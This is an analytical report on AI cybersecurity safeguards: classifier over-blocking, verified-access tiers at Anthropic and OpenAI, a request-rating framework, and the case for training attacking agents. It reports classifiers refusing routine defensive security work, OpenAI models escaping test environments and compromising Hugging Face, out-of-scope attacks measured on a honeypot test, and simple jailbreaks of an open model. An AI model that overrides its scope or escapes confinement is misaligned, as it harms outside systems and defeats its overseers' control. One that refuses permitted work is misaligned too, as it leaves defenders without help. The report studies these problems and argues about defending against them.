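Malware reverse engineering, a form of malware analysis, is on the benign list. Yet in guidance for later models, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) tells users that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. These statements are compatible if the list describes what Anthropic wants to allow and the guidance describes what the classifiers may do in practice. Mistakes would be unsurprising, since an analyst's conversation may contain the same malicious code as an attacker's. A mistaken block can still keep an analyst from finishing the job, but better classifiers could prevent such blocks without a change of policy.

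Anthropic drew a new boundary for Opus 5, which may search for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. Programmers write source code, and compiling turns it into a form that computers can run but people find hard to read. Anthropic reasons that developers have the source code for their own products, while attackers often have only the compiled version.

The type of file is therefore only weak, indirect evidence of who is asking. Anyone can download the source code of an open-source program, including someone who plans to attack its users. But a hospital that buys commercial software usually gets only the compiled version and can't use Opus 5 to check it. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs, but it blocks their requests too.

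### Complaints from security researchers

Security researcher Matt Suiche said that a request to write secure code was enough to trigger the switch to Opus 4.8, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review* (O'Connor, 2026) describes several weeks of use with the threat researcher Thomas Roccia, during which even small security questions triggered the switch, as did some unrelated to security. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5 with feature that lets users toggle between* (2026) mentions similar criticism from biology researchers and AI developers.

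Secure coding and incident response are on Anthropic's benign list, so by its own standard most of these blocks were mistakes. Suiche suspected the classifiers were matching keywords. Anthropic's account of how they work doesn't fit simple keyword matching, but a trained classifier can still learn to associate security vocabulary with harm. The complaints can't show how common the mistakes were, because people whose requests went through had less reason to contact a journalist.

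### What the session rate leaves out

Anthropic reported at the launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8. That figure covers all users, most of whom were presumably not doing security work. If 3% of sessions were defensive security work and 90% of those triggered the switch, they would make up only 2.7% of all sessions. Anthropic's figure could therefore be correct even if defenders could hardly use the model.

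The figure includes switches for biology, chemistry and suspected copying, so fewer than 5% of sessions switched because of cybersecurity. It also comes from early data, collected before Anthropic added the classifier that flagged harmless coding more often. A defender would want to know the share of defensive sessions that triggered a switch.

To test the Opus 5 classifiers, Anthropic took a sample of security-related conversations with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. The Opus 5 classifiers blocked far fewer of these than the Fable 5 classifiers did, but caught nearly as many harmful examples in a separate set.

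In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic says it expects the model's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. On traffic where the Fable 5 classifiers would intervene 1,000 times, the Opus 5 classifiers would intervene about 150 times. If both catch nearly the same harmful requests, not many more than 150 of the 1,000 interventions can have been for harmful requests. The other 850 or so would be for requests that Anthropic is willing to let Opus 5 answer. Not all of those were mistakes, because some were searches of source code that Anthropic had blocked on purpose, but the calculation suggests that Fable 5's margin was very wide.

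These tests depend on Anthropic's own judgments. Anthropic compiled the harmful examples, which may be easier to recognize than what real attackers write. The language model that selected the defensive conversations could also make some of the same mistakes as the classifiers.

### Rating a request by its content

Linder and colleagues at the AI security company Irregular proposed a more flexible system four months before Fable 5 came out. The system rates each request on five dimensions and lets the developer decide which combinations to refuse.

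| Dimension | Question | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack would the model carry out? | Almost none to nearly all |
| Offensive risk | If the user were an attacker, how much harm could follow? | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise does the answer demonstrate? | A novice's to that of an expert with ten years' experience |
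| Defensive benefit | How much would the answer improve the user's security? | Negligible to essential |
| Expected frequency | How often would legitimate users ask for this? | Almost never to routinely |

If a user asks a model to check a company's code for typing errors, the model's help contributes nothing to an attack. Checking the code for common vulnerabilities contributes a little, and writing exploits too contributes much more. If the user also asks the model to find targets and attack them, the model would be doing nearly all the work of the attack.

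Contribution and complexity together indicate how much an answer would raise an attacker's chance of success. Combined with the possible harm, they give a rough measure of the answer's value to an attacker. Its value to defenders depends on how much it helps and how many people need it. The researchers judge the danger of each answer separately but add up the benefit over all users, because a small share of attacks does most of the damage, while the benefits are spread across many defenders.

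Ratings can separate requests that a list of activities might group together. For example, two requests in the study were for ways to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a type of network equipment. MITRE's ATT&CK catalog classifies both as the same technique, but the experts rated the network equipment request as riskier, more difficult and less common among legitimate users.

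The developer still has to choose the rules well. One strict policy in the paper allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would block a request to review a company's internet domain settings and suggest more secure ones, because the experts rated the risk as medium, even though they thought the answer would contribute nothing to an attack. A more permissive policy that uses all five dimensions would allow the request.

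Anthropic bases its categories on many of the same considerations, such as possible harm and the balance between what attackers and defenders gain. But once it has put an activity in a category, it no longer applies those considerations to individual requests. With separate ratings, a developer could allow a common, low-risk version of an activity and refuse a rare, dangerous one.

### How Irregular tested the framework

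Security experts wrote harmless, dual-use and malicious requests and rated them by technical content, ignoring the user's stated purpose. They then looked for pairs of requests that had identical ratings but that a sensible policy might treat differently. When they found such a pair, they added a rating dimension or changed a definition. They stopped when they could find no more obvious pairs.

This is a reasonable way to learn which distinctions matter to experts, but it doesn't show that a classifier based on the framework would make fewer mistakes than Anthropic's. The same people designed the framework and looked for counterexamples to it, and they didn't test it on real traffic. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* describes the result as a synthesis of expert judgment, not an objective measurement.

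The experts mostly agreed on how much a request would contribute to an attack, but their estimates of how often legitimate users would make it depended heavily on where each expert had worked. The researchers recommend estimating this from data instead. They do not settle how to rate requests automatically, which a service with millions of users would need to do.

### What a request can't reveal

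The framework ignores what users say about themselves, so they can't get more help by describing themselves convincingly. The drawback is that a penetration tester and an intruder who send the same request get the same answer. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help exploiting a certain flaw, and 950 of them have permission to test the system. A policy based only on the content of requests can either refuse everyone or help everyone, including the 50 attackers.

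A request that legitimate users rarely make is somewhat more suspicious, but the frequency rating helps only a little because defenders also have rare tasks, such as replacing a security certificate or investigating a major break-in. Anthropic's high-risk category has the same limit, because the difference between legitimate and harmful work there is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

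Linder and colleagues acknowledge that rating requests one at a time can miss an attack spread over many requests, each of which contributes little. Anthropic looks beyond single requests by training its classifiers on long tasks and reviewing past use for signs of misuse. A longer record may show that someone is breaking into a network, but it can't show whether the network's owner agreed to it.

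## Verified access and restricted outputs for cyber defenders

If a developer can't tell from a conversation whether a network's owner agreed to a test, it can look for evidence elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer verified access, giving a less restricted model only to users whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic also sells the results of a powerful model's security work to customers who can't instruct the model themselves.

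### Favoring defenders

By mid-2025, policy researchers were calling the general strategy "differential access". A developer following it decides who may use an AI system's cyber abilities, and how freely, so that defenders gain more than attackers. Besides keeping attackers out, this involves helping defenders adopt the tools, because a hospital that could safely use one may lack the staff or money to adopt it.

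The developer should restrict access more tightly when the abilities are more dangerous. If free models already offer the abilities, the developer can promote and even subsidize access. Stronger abilities should have tiers of access. Makers of operating systems might get a nearly unrestricted model, while a small security firm might get help with a demonstration exploit but not with planning an attack on a particular target. For abilities that would let a novice attack as skillfully as a government's hackers, the developer would deny access by default and admit only a few defenders.

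Most attack skills have a defensive counterpart:

| Attacker's skill | Defender's counterpart |
|---|---|
| Gathering information about a target | Tracking threats and one's own systems |
| Writing malware and attack tools | Writing and automating security tools |
| Using tools to carry out the routine steps of an attack | Running and adjusting security controls |
| Staying hidden during and after an attack | Detecting intruders and responding to them |
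| Getting in through software flaws or by deceiving people | Removing flaws and weak settings in advance |

Some of these pairs overlap more than others. Finding a flaw is the same task for attackers and defenders, but hiding from a security team is a different task from catching someone who hides. A developer could offer everyone help with detection, but a penetration tester needs help with most of the tasks in the left column.

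A developer could authorize many independent researchers for dual-use work and monitor them, or bring together a few major software suppliers to fix flaws before a wider release. It could also subsidize startups that protect critical infrastructure. In the most restricted scheme, the owner of a powerful system would run simulated attacks for other organizations, which would receive the findings without using the system.

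### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI began in February 2026 with a pilot that relied on identity and trust checks. It acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions meant to prevent harm had slowed honest work. A separate, invitation-only program served researchers who needed more capable or less restricted models.

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access that OpenAI had in place by May. The public used GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Approved defenders used the same model with fewer blocks on tasks such as analyzing malware and checking patches. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less and which differed little in skill.

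OpenAI illustrated the access levels with a publicly known flaw. The standard model declined to write an exploit for it, but GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote one, along with a practice server to try it on. When asked to run the exploit against a live server, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access offered a safer check instead, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the live test.

In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, provides general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red provides models trained for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, to people who research vulnerabilities, test exploits or run simulated attacks.

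Individuals and organizations can apply for either tier. OpenAI verifies their identity, has them attest that their work is authorized, limits them to approved uses and monitors what they do. Since September 1, every individual account has also needed a hardware security key, a small device required to log in, so a stolen password isn't enough.

OpenAI has since become more cautious about misuse. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that the successor announced in November has stricter protections and that OpenAI trained it to pay closer attention to a user's intent. The announcement came after AI agents had escaped from test environments that summer.

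### What a 95% completion rate means

In August, OpenAI published results from an internal test of how often each model responded to advanced requests, such as combining exploits, bypassing login checks and gaining extra privileges on a computer.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
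| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the external filters raised Sol's completion rate by only half a percentage point. Without them, the model itself still declined 98% of the requests. Approving a user and switching off the filters therefore barely helps with this kind of work unless the developer also supplies a model trained to refuse less.

A filter can change the outcome only when the model would have answered, so the result doesn't show that the filters are weak. They might have blocked nearly all of the requests that Sol refused. The filters would matter most against someone who had found a way past the model's own refusals, and OpenAI reports no such attempts in this test.

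The 2.0% figure may also understate Blue's usefulness. OpenAI intends Blue for malware analysis, incident response and similar tasks, but the test mostly covers attack work that OpenAI assigns to Red. A better measure would be the share of ordinary defensive requests Blue completes, compared with the same model under standard safeguards.

A high completion rate doesn't measure how much a model helps defenders, because a willing model can give a wrong or useless answer. On another OpenAI test, which involved finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol. The rate also doesn't measure misuse. One sample request is for a tool that gets around a Mac's password protections to read data saved by the browser. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it, and the other three setups refused. The request gives no purpose, and either a penetration tester or a thief might need such a tool.

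Whether 95.0% is a good result depends on who is sending the requests. Refusing the other 5% of requests is mostly a nuisance if almost all of Red's users are honest, but if many of them aren't, the 95.0% measures how readily the model helps attackers.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's first verification program had one level. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approval could unlock high-risk dual-use work but not prohibited work. A separate program, Project Glasswing, gave Mythos models to organizations that protect critical software. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. It announced the change in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The table shows Anthropic's conditions as of early December.

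| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, imitating attackers, writing exploits and attack tools | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
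| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main security conditions | Login with more than a password; from December 15, a method that resists phishing | Phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

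An individual must show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations that want Red Team Access must also provide evidence of their work. A penetration testing firm can qualify with an industry accreditation or recent credit for finding a published flaw. A smaller firm without such credentials needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and proof of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

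Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic's published examples of these don't include evading security software, which was on its prohibited list in July. Approved testers may now get help with evasion, because Red Team Access covers imitating attackers, who routinely evade security software.

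### What vetting can and can't establish

OpenAI wrote in May that wider access depends on knowing who is using a model, what systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorized. An identity check establishes only who the user is. Anthropic goes further by requiring a company's own red team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. That confirmation is a promise about future tests, which the model cannot verify when a request arrives.

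Vetting can still greatly reduce the share of attackers among the people who get access. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 people who want help exploiting a flaw are attackers. If a program approves 760 of the 950 honest applicants and only two of the attackers, the attackers' share falls from one in 20 applicants to about one in 380 approved users. The program also turns away 190 honest applicants, and the two approved attackers are more dangerous than before because they now have a model that rarely refuses.

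Someone who takes over an approved account avoids the vetting. Login rules and company-controlled devices make accounts harder to take over, and limits on the number of users leave fewer accounts to steal. An employee with legitimate access can get past all of these measures, so the developer also has to monitor how people use the model. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data for this purpose, but it exempts some organizations and can't examine their sessions later in the same way.

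Neither company appears to have published how often approved users misuse these programs, and there seem to be no publicly confirmed cases. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare, because Red opened only in August and Anthropic's tiers in October, and investigators often can't tell which model, if any, helped an attacker. The companies could provide much better evidence by publishing how many accounts they have approved and suspended, and how many of the suspended accounts had been stolen.

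Careful vetting of users also doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July did so without a malicious user. Cisco's security research group, Talos, notes that OpenAI had deliberately removed the model's guardrails for the test it escaped from. OpenAI now advises Daybreak users to work in isolated environments, define which systems are in scope and have software review risky actions before the model takes them. It strongly encourages the automatic review but doesn't require it.

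### Results without the model

Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest arrangement because a malicious user can try to steer the model toward harm. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an alternative, Claude Security, which is available to business customers. A customer selects some of its own code, and Mythos 5 scans it in the background. The customer then receives a list of flaws, each with a type, severity rating, confidence rating and suggested fix.

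The customer can't ask Mythos 5 for an exploit, even for an honest reason. To apply a fix, the customer uses whichever models its organization already has, and a person must approve every patch. This limits what a dishonest customer can get, but it also means that an honest company that doubts a severity rating can't have Mythos 5 prove it.

Approved security companies can serve their own customers in a similar way. Anthropic distinguishes these arrangements by how much access the customer has to the model. In a managed service, the security company's staff operate the model and check its work, and the customer receives only a finished report or repaired code. In a constrained product, the customer uses software built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Any other product, such as one that lets customers write their own prompts, is unconstrained.

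In October, Anthropic was accepting applications only for managed services, where a person stands between the model and the customer. By December, it had also opened applications for constrained products, but only for defensive work and with data retention switched on. It wasn't yet accepting unconstrained products. Each service or product needs its own approval, because a company that uses a model responsibly on its own network could still sell a badly designed tool.

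### When a finding helps an attacker

Restricted output can still do harm, because a list of serious flaws is valuable to an attacker who steals it from the customer. Much commercial software also contains open-source code that other companies use, so a flaw in one customer's program may exist in many other programs.

A public patch carries a similar risk because it points to the mistake it repairs. Lee's test with GLM 5.3 showed how cheaply an open model can turn a published fix into an exploit before users receive the fix. Keeping Mythos 5 from writing exploits may therefore save defenders some time, but an attacker can still give Mythos 5's findings to another model.

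Under *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic will wait 30 days after a patch is available before it shares full technical details of flaws reported from January 2027 onward. The delay gives people time to install the patch. Anthropic shortened it from 45 days because it has seen more cases of others independently finding the same flaws, which makes long secrecy less useful.

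Thirty days may not be enough for everyone to install a security update. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks. Some of the others would probably still be exposed when the details came out.

### Organizations that can't qualify

Murphy and Stone are mainly concerned with what they call trailing-edge organizations, which run old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install updates. Many of these organizations have escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. If AI makes each attack cheaper, that protection disappears, and these organizations have little capacity to defend themselves with AI.

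Verified access could widen this gap. In the same British survey, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity at login. Even Anthropic's lowest tier requires it. The requirement is reasonable because poorly protected accounts are easy to steal, but it excludes many of the organizations that most need help.

The companies have responded mostly with money and services. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for organizations that provide essential services. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software and scans open-source projects for free. Managed services may help more in the long run, because a school can hire an approved firm without qualifying for a tier itself.

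After a vulnerability is found, someone still has to install the fix. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also consider repair the main bottleneck. A longer list of flaws may be of little use to a town with one overworked technician unless the town also gets help repairing them.

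### Who decides who may defend

These programs give private companies influence over who gets the best defensive tools. Anthropic may turn away an organization if its main business isn't defense or if Anthropic can't confirm its identity. Anthropic also considers whether local law could force an applicant to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

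OpenAI has also made its own choices about who gets access. *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company opened Daybreak to Ukraine to protect civilian infrastructure, and OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes access for NATO's core institutions. Many people would agree with both decisions, but a water company in a country that neither OpenAI nor the US government favors needs the same protection and has no public body to appeal to.

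Cisco Talos argues that an organization should control the safeguards on its own security tools, because a provider can change its policy overnight or block a request in the middle of an attack. An organization could run its own model, keep one as a backup (which Hugging Face also advises), or share one with others in its industry. Cisco Talos concedes that the first option requires expensive hardware and specialized staff, and that organizations sharing a model would have to agree on rules.

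An organization's own safeguards can't protect the public from that organization, so a developer still has to decide who receives a dangerous model. That decision could be more public. For example, Britain's law on testing image generators lets a minister authorize testers under published regulations. Public criteria and an independent appeals process would address much of the objection to these programs without opening them to everyone.

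### Attackers with open models

Attackers may not need to get into these programs. Five members of Anthropic's staff tested GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview.

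Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about five months before publishing these tests, so restricting it gave defenders a head start of months. By October, they had found more than 100,000 flaws through Glasswing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). The head start helped only with the flaws that people also repaired.

Blanco also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, since attackers don't announce which model they used.

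When an open model already matches a restricted one, strict vetting mostly inconveniences defenders, so a developer following differential access would loosen it. The case for vetting is stronger for abilities that no open model has yet. Anthropic's tiers cover both kinds of ability, so the company would need to move tasks to lower tiers as open models improve.

### Confidential work as training data

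Defenders who join a program also have to trust the developer with their secrets. In late October, OpenAI told participants that from November 29 it would train models on Daybreak Blue sessions, even for users who had switched training off. KIberblick's *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (2026), a German account of the dispute, explains that OpenAI had previously excluded these sessions. Daybreak requires extra account protection, which automatically switches training off when enabled.

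OpenAI said it wanted the data to improve its safeguards against cyber misuse. The plan covered only personal accounts, not business accounts. Security researchers objected because their sessions can contain details of unpatched flaws, often from clients to whom they have promised confidentiality. OpenAI then promised personal users a way to opt out but had not explained by November 1 how it would work. It kept the right to use a session for safety purposes if the session was flagged in a safety review.

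OpenAI's plan to train on Daybreak sessions had a reasonable purpose, since real defensive work could teach a filter to stop blocking honest users. But OpenAI can monitor a session for misuse without training a model on it, and a researcher who accepts monitoring hasn't agreed to training. The plan also gave independent researchers less protection than businesses, although both may handle the same kinds of secrets. If researchers respond by keeping their most sensitive work out of Daybreak, OpenAI will lose both the data it wanted and some of the program's defensive benefit. Asking for consent first would avoid much of that loss.

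## Models trained to attack on defenders' behalf

Vetting people for access to an attack-capable model is worthwhile only if the model gives defenders something a safer one couldn't. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that it does. The paper is a position paper with no experiments of its own, but since it appeared in February, OpenAI has released four cybersecurity models whose results bear on several of its claims.

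### The argument for teaching agents to hack

The argument starts from the economics of crime. Someone who attacks for money will try a target when

p × V > c,

where p is the chance of success, V is the gain from a success and c is the cost of an attempt. Suppose breaking into a small firm is worth $2,000. If each attempt takes $1,000 of a skilled person's time, the attack pays only when it works more than half the time. If an AI agent costs $10 per attempt, the attack pays when it works more than one time in 200.

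Zhuo and colleagues think the cost of skilled labor has protected a huge number of obscure and badly maintained systems that nobody found worth attacking. Agents would remove this protection even without being expert hackers, because an attacker can tolerate thousands of failures. The researchers conclude that defenders need attacking agents of their own to learn which flaws an attacker could really exploit and anticipate how attacks will unfold. They also argue that existing safeguards won't keep such agents away from attackers, so defenders gain little by going without them.

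They propose to train these agents in cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real systems. Ranges suit this training because an exploit either works or doesn't, which gives a clear signal to learn from. The strongest agents would never leave the range. Their findings would become patches, tests and training material for separate defensive agents, which developers could release more widely. Anthropic built its chatbot classifiers in a similar way, keeping the model that wrote the attacks inside the company.

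### Proving which flaws are serious

The best evidence on severity comes from the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, 2026, reproduced 1,724 kernel flaws and developed working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown, and that the exploits could give someone with an ordinary account full control of the machine. OpenAI says the run cost $1.2 million, about $1,270 for each exploited flaw.

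A maintainer with 1,724 reports and limited time could reasonably start with those 948. The other 776 still need attention, because they may be harmless or may just have been too hard for this model. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, run with the same software around it, exploited only 166 flaws. The two models may not have worked on the same flaws, so we can't say how many GPT-6 Cyber exploited after Sol had failed. But a defender who had taken Sol's failures as proof of safety would probably have been wrong about some of the flaws.

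Even with an exploit in hand, a defender also needs to know the organization's systems to judge how urgent a flaw is. These exploits require an attacker who can already run programs on the machine, so the flaws are more serious on a university server with thousands of accounts than on a machine that only one administrator can reach.

OpenAI also used GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox, where it found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. According to Bot Mutiny, it also showed that 30 known issues were more severe than anyone had reported. The 30 support this part of the argument better than the 81 do, because a model can find a flaw without being able to exploit it, as the tests of Claude Opus 5 showed. The 30 issues had already been found, and OpenAI added a better estimate of their danger. It would help to know how many known issues the researchers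 checked, since 30 out of 40 would mean that ordinary severity ratings are unreliable and 30 out of 3,000 would not.

### What attack training changes

These results don't show how much OpenAI's specialized training contributed, because GPT-6 Cyber is also built on a newer general model, GPT-6 Astra. The August results for GPT-5.6-Cyber are more informative because OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it is built on. OpenAI compared them on four tests, using its own implementations of ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

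| Test | Task | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into a working exploit | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Severity of new flaws | Find unknown flaws in current software, prove the greatest possible impact and describe it accurately | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Discovery and report writing | Find serious flaws in a program, prove them and write a good report | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| ExploitBench | Build a full exploit with more defenses on and less information about the flaw | GPT-5.6 Sol |

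OpenAI believes that GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower on discovery and report writing because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. If so, the training may not have made the model worse at finding flaws. The score combines finding, proving and explaining flaws, so a lower score doesn't show which of the three caused it.

The difference matters to a defender in any case, because the programmer who repairs a flaw is often not the person who found it, and works from the report. An attacker doesn't need a report. Training that rewards only working exploits would therefore neglect the report writing that repairs depend on, although OpenAI doesn't say how it rewarded this model.

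ExploitBench's standard setting limits a model to 300 turns, meaning rounds in which it acts and sees the result. Sol did best in this setting and used fewer tokens. When OpenAI allowed 600 turns, the gap narrowed. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason longer, so it may need more turns and tokens to reach some of the same exploits.

The ExploitGym result is also ambiguous, because some of Sol's lower score could be due to refusals. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to be more skillful and to refuse less, while Sol declines nearly all advanced attack requests even without external filters. Refusals can't explain the whole difference, since a model that refused most exploit work would hardly have led on ExploitBench. A count of refusals on each test would show how much of the improvement was skill.

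Outside its benchmarks, OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, three critical ones in a popular database, at least five in a mobile operating system, and more than 400 in an operating system kernel. OpenAI quotes an early customer, Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps, as saying the model solved problems in less than a day that earlier models had failed to solve in weeks. These results are useful to defenders, but they are weak evidence that attack training helps, because nobody reports testing Sol on the same programs with the same amount of computation.

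GPT-6 Cyber raised the score on ExploitGym from 32.1% to 48.5%. OpenAI says it also beats Astra on most cyber tasks, but Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, reports that an outside assessment by Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks. OpenAI rates both models Critical, its highest rating for cyber capability, while GPT-5.6-Cyber had only reached High.

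Most of the skill seems to come from general progress, with specialized training adding a smaller amount. Opus 5, which Anthropic gave no cyber-focused training, is further evidence for this. If this is right, a specialized model may be useful to defenders mainly because it doesn't refuse the work.

### Anticipating attackers

Zhuo and colleagues say that current tools can find vulnerabilities but struggle to predict how attacks will occur. They claim that attacking agents would let defenders model attackers' behavior at scale, as well as sort flaws better.

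A list of 948 exploitable flaws shows a defender what an attacker could do, but it doesn't predict what the attacker will do. An intruder needs only one of the flaws, or none if someone has reused a password. Which option an attacker chooses depends on their goals, knowledge and resources.

The run on Linux produced at least 10 previously unknown exploitation techniques, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), which is closer to a forecast of what attackers might do. Learning about a technique before criminals use it could be more useful than learning about another flaw, since one new protection might stop every exploit that uses the technique. It is unknown whether criminals would have found the same techniques.

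The claim is most plausible where attackers also use AI agents. The defender's and attacker's agents may be built on similar models with similar training, and would then tend to try the same things. A human intruder may do something quite different.

Researchers could test this by having an agent rank the flaws in widely used software by how likely attackers are to exploit them, waiting a year, and comparing the ranking with the flaws that attackers actually used. The baseline should be a simple ranking by software popularity, because it might do nearly as well. Zhuo and colleagues report no such test. Ant International came closer when it trained fraud detectors on a simulated fraudster's payments and found modest gains on real fraud.

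### How weak are the safeguards?

The paper examines five kinds of safeguard and finds all of them inadequate. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, but a model that reasons well about programs can work out attacks that weren't in the data. They can train a model to refuse, but a little further training undoes this. Editing a model's internal representations often fails in situations the developer didn't foresee. Filters on prompts and answers can miss an attack made up of many harmless-looking steps. Access controls stop working once a model can be downloaded, because nobody can update or recall the copies.

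This is largely right for downloadable models. Anthropic's staff used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time. Filtering training data may be more durable than the paper suggests, as *Deep Ignorance* found for biology. But Opus 5's rapid improvement at exploits supports the paper's view that reasoning ability can replace specific training.

The case against safeguards on hosted models is much weaker. Testers spent 1,700 hours on Anthropic's newest chatbot classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. A developer that runs the model can also monitor accounts over time and close them. These safeguards sometimes fail, but they make attacks take more effort, which the paper's own economic argument implies will prevent some of them.

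If the safeguards did fail completely, attackers would have capable agents, and it would make little sense to deny such agents to defenders. It would still be unclear whether defenders should spend their next dollar on an attacking agent or on installing updates faster.

The paper also relies on controls similar to those it criticizes. It warns that restricted models can leak or that others can rebuild them, then proposes confining agents trained to attack to restricted tiers and closed ranges. The researchers could reply that a few audited laboratories are easier to secure than a public service with millions of users. That seems true of preventing theft, but a range also has to prevent the agent itself from escaping.

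### Staying inside the authorized scope

In July 2026, OpenAI models tested with reduced safeguards compromised Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it released on August 10, was not one of them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still investigating the incident when it released the model.

This is the most serious evidence against the proposal to train attacking agents in ranges. A developer's own testing harmed an outside company. Zhuo and colleagues had called for strict isolation of the network and the agent's tools. The incident arguably shows the need for their standard, but it also shows that a leading laboratory could fail to meet it.

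OpenAI responded partly by changing the model. *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities "while staying within the scope that researchers set". To measure whether the model stays within scope, OpenAI built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot, which draws on the July incident. The model gets a difficult assignment surrounded by supporting services that are deliberately easy to compromise, and attacking any of those services counts as a violation.

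Riley reports that without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. When OpenAI added the instructions it uses in deployment, it observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

This is a large improvement on the failure OpenAI had already seen. Some of it may come from the newer general model underneath, so the figures don't isolate the effect of scope training. Even after 1,000 runs without a violation, a true violation rate as high as 0.3% would still be plausible. A large vulnerability search can involve many runs, and a model that exploits flaws more skillfully can do more damage in the few where it exceeds its scope, so isolation and monitoring remain necessary.

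Scope training also doesn't prevent misuse by users who give the model a false scope. If a thief tells the model that a stolen laptop is an authorized target, the model can attack it without leaving the scope it was given.

### Attack and defense in the same match

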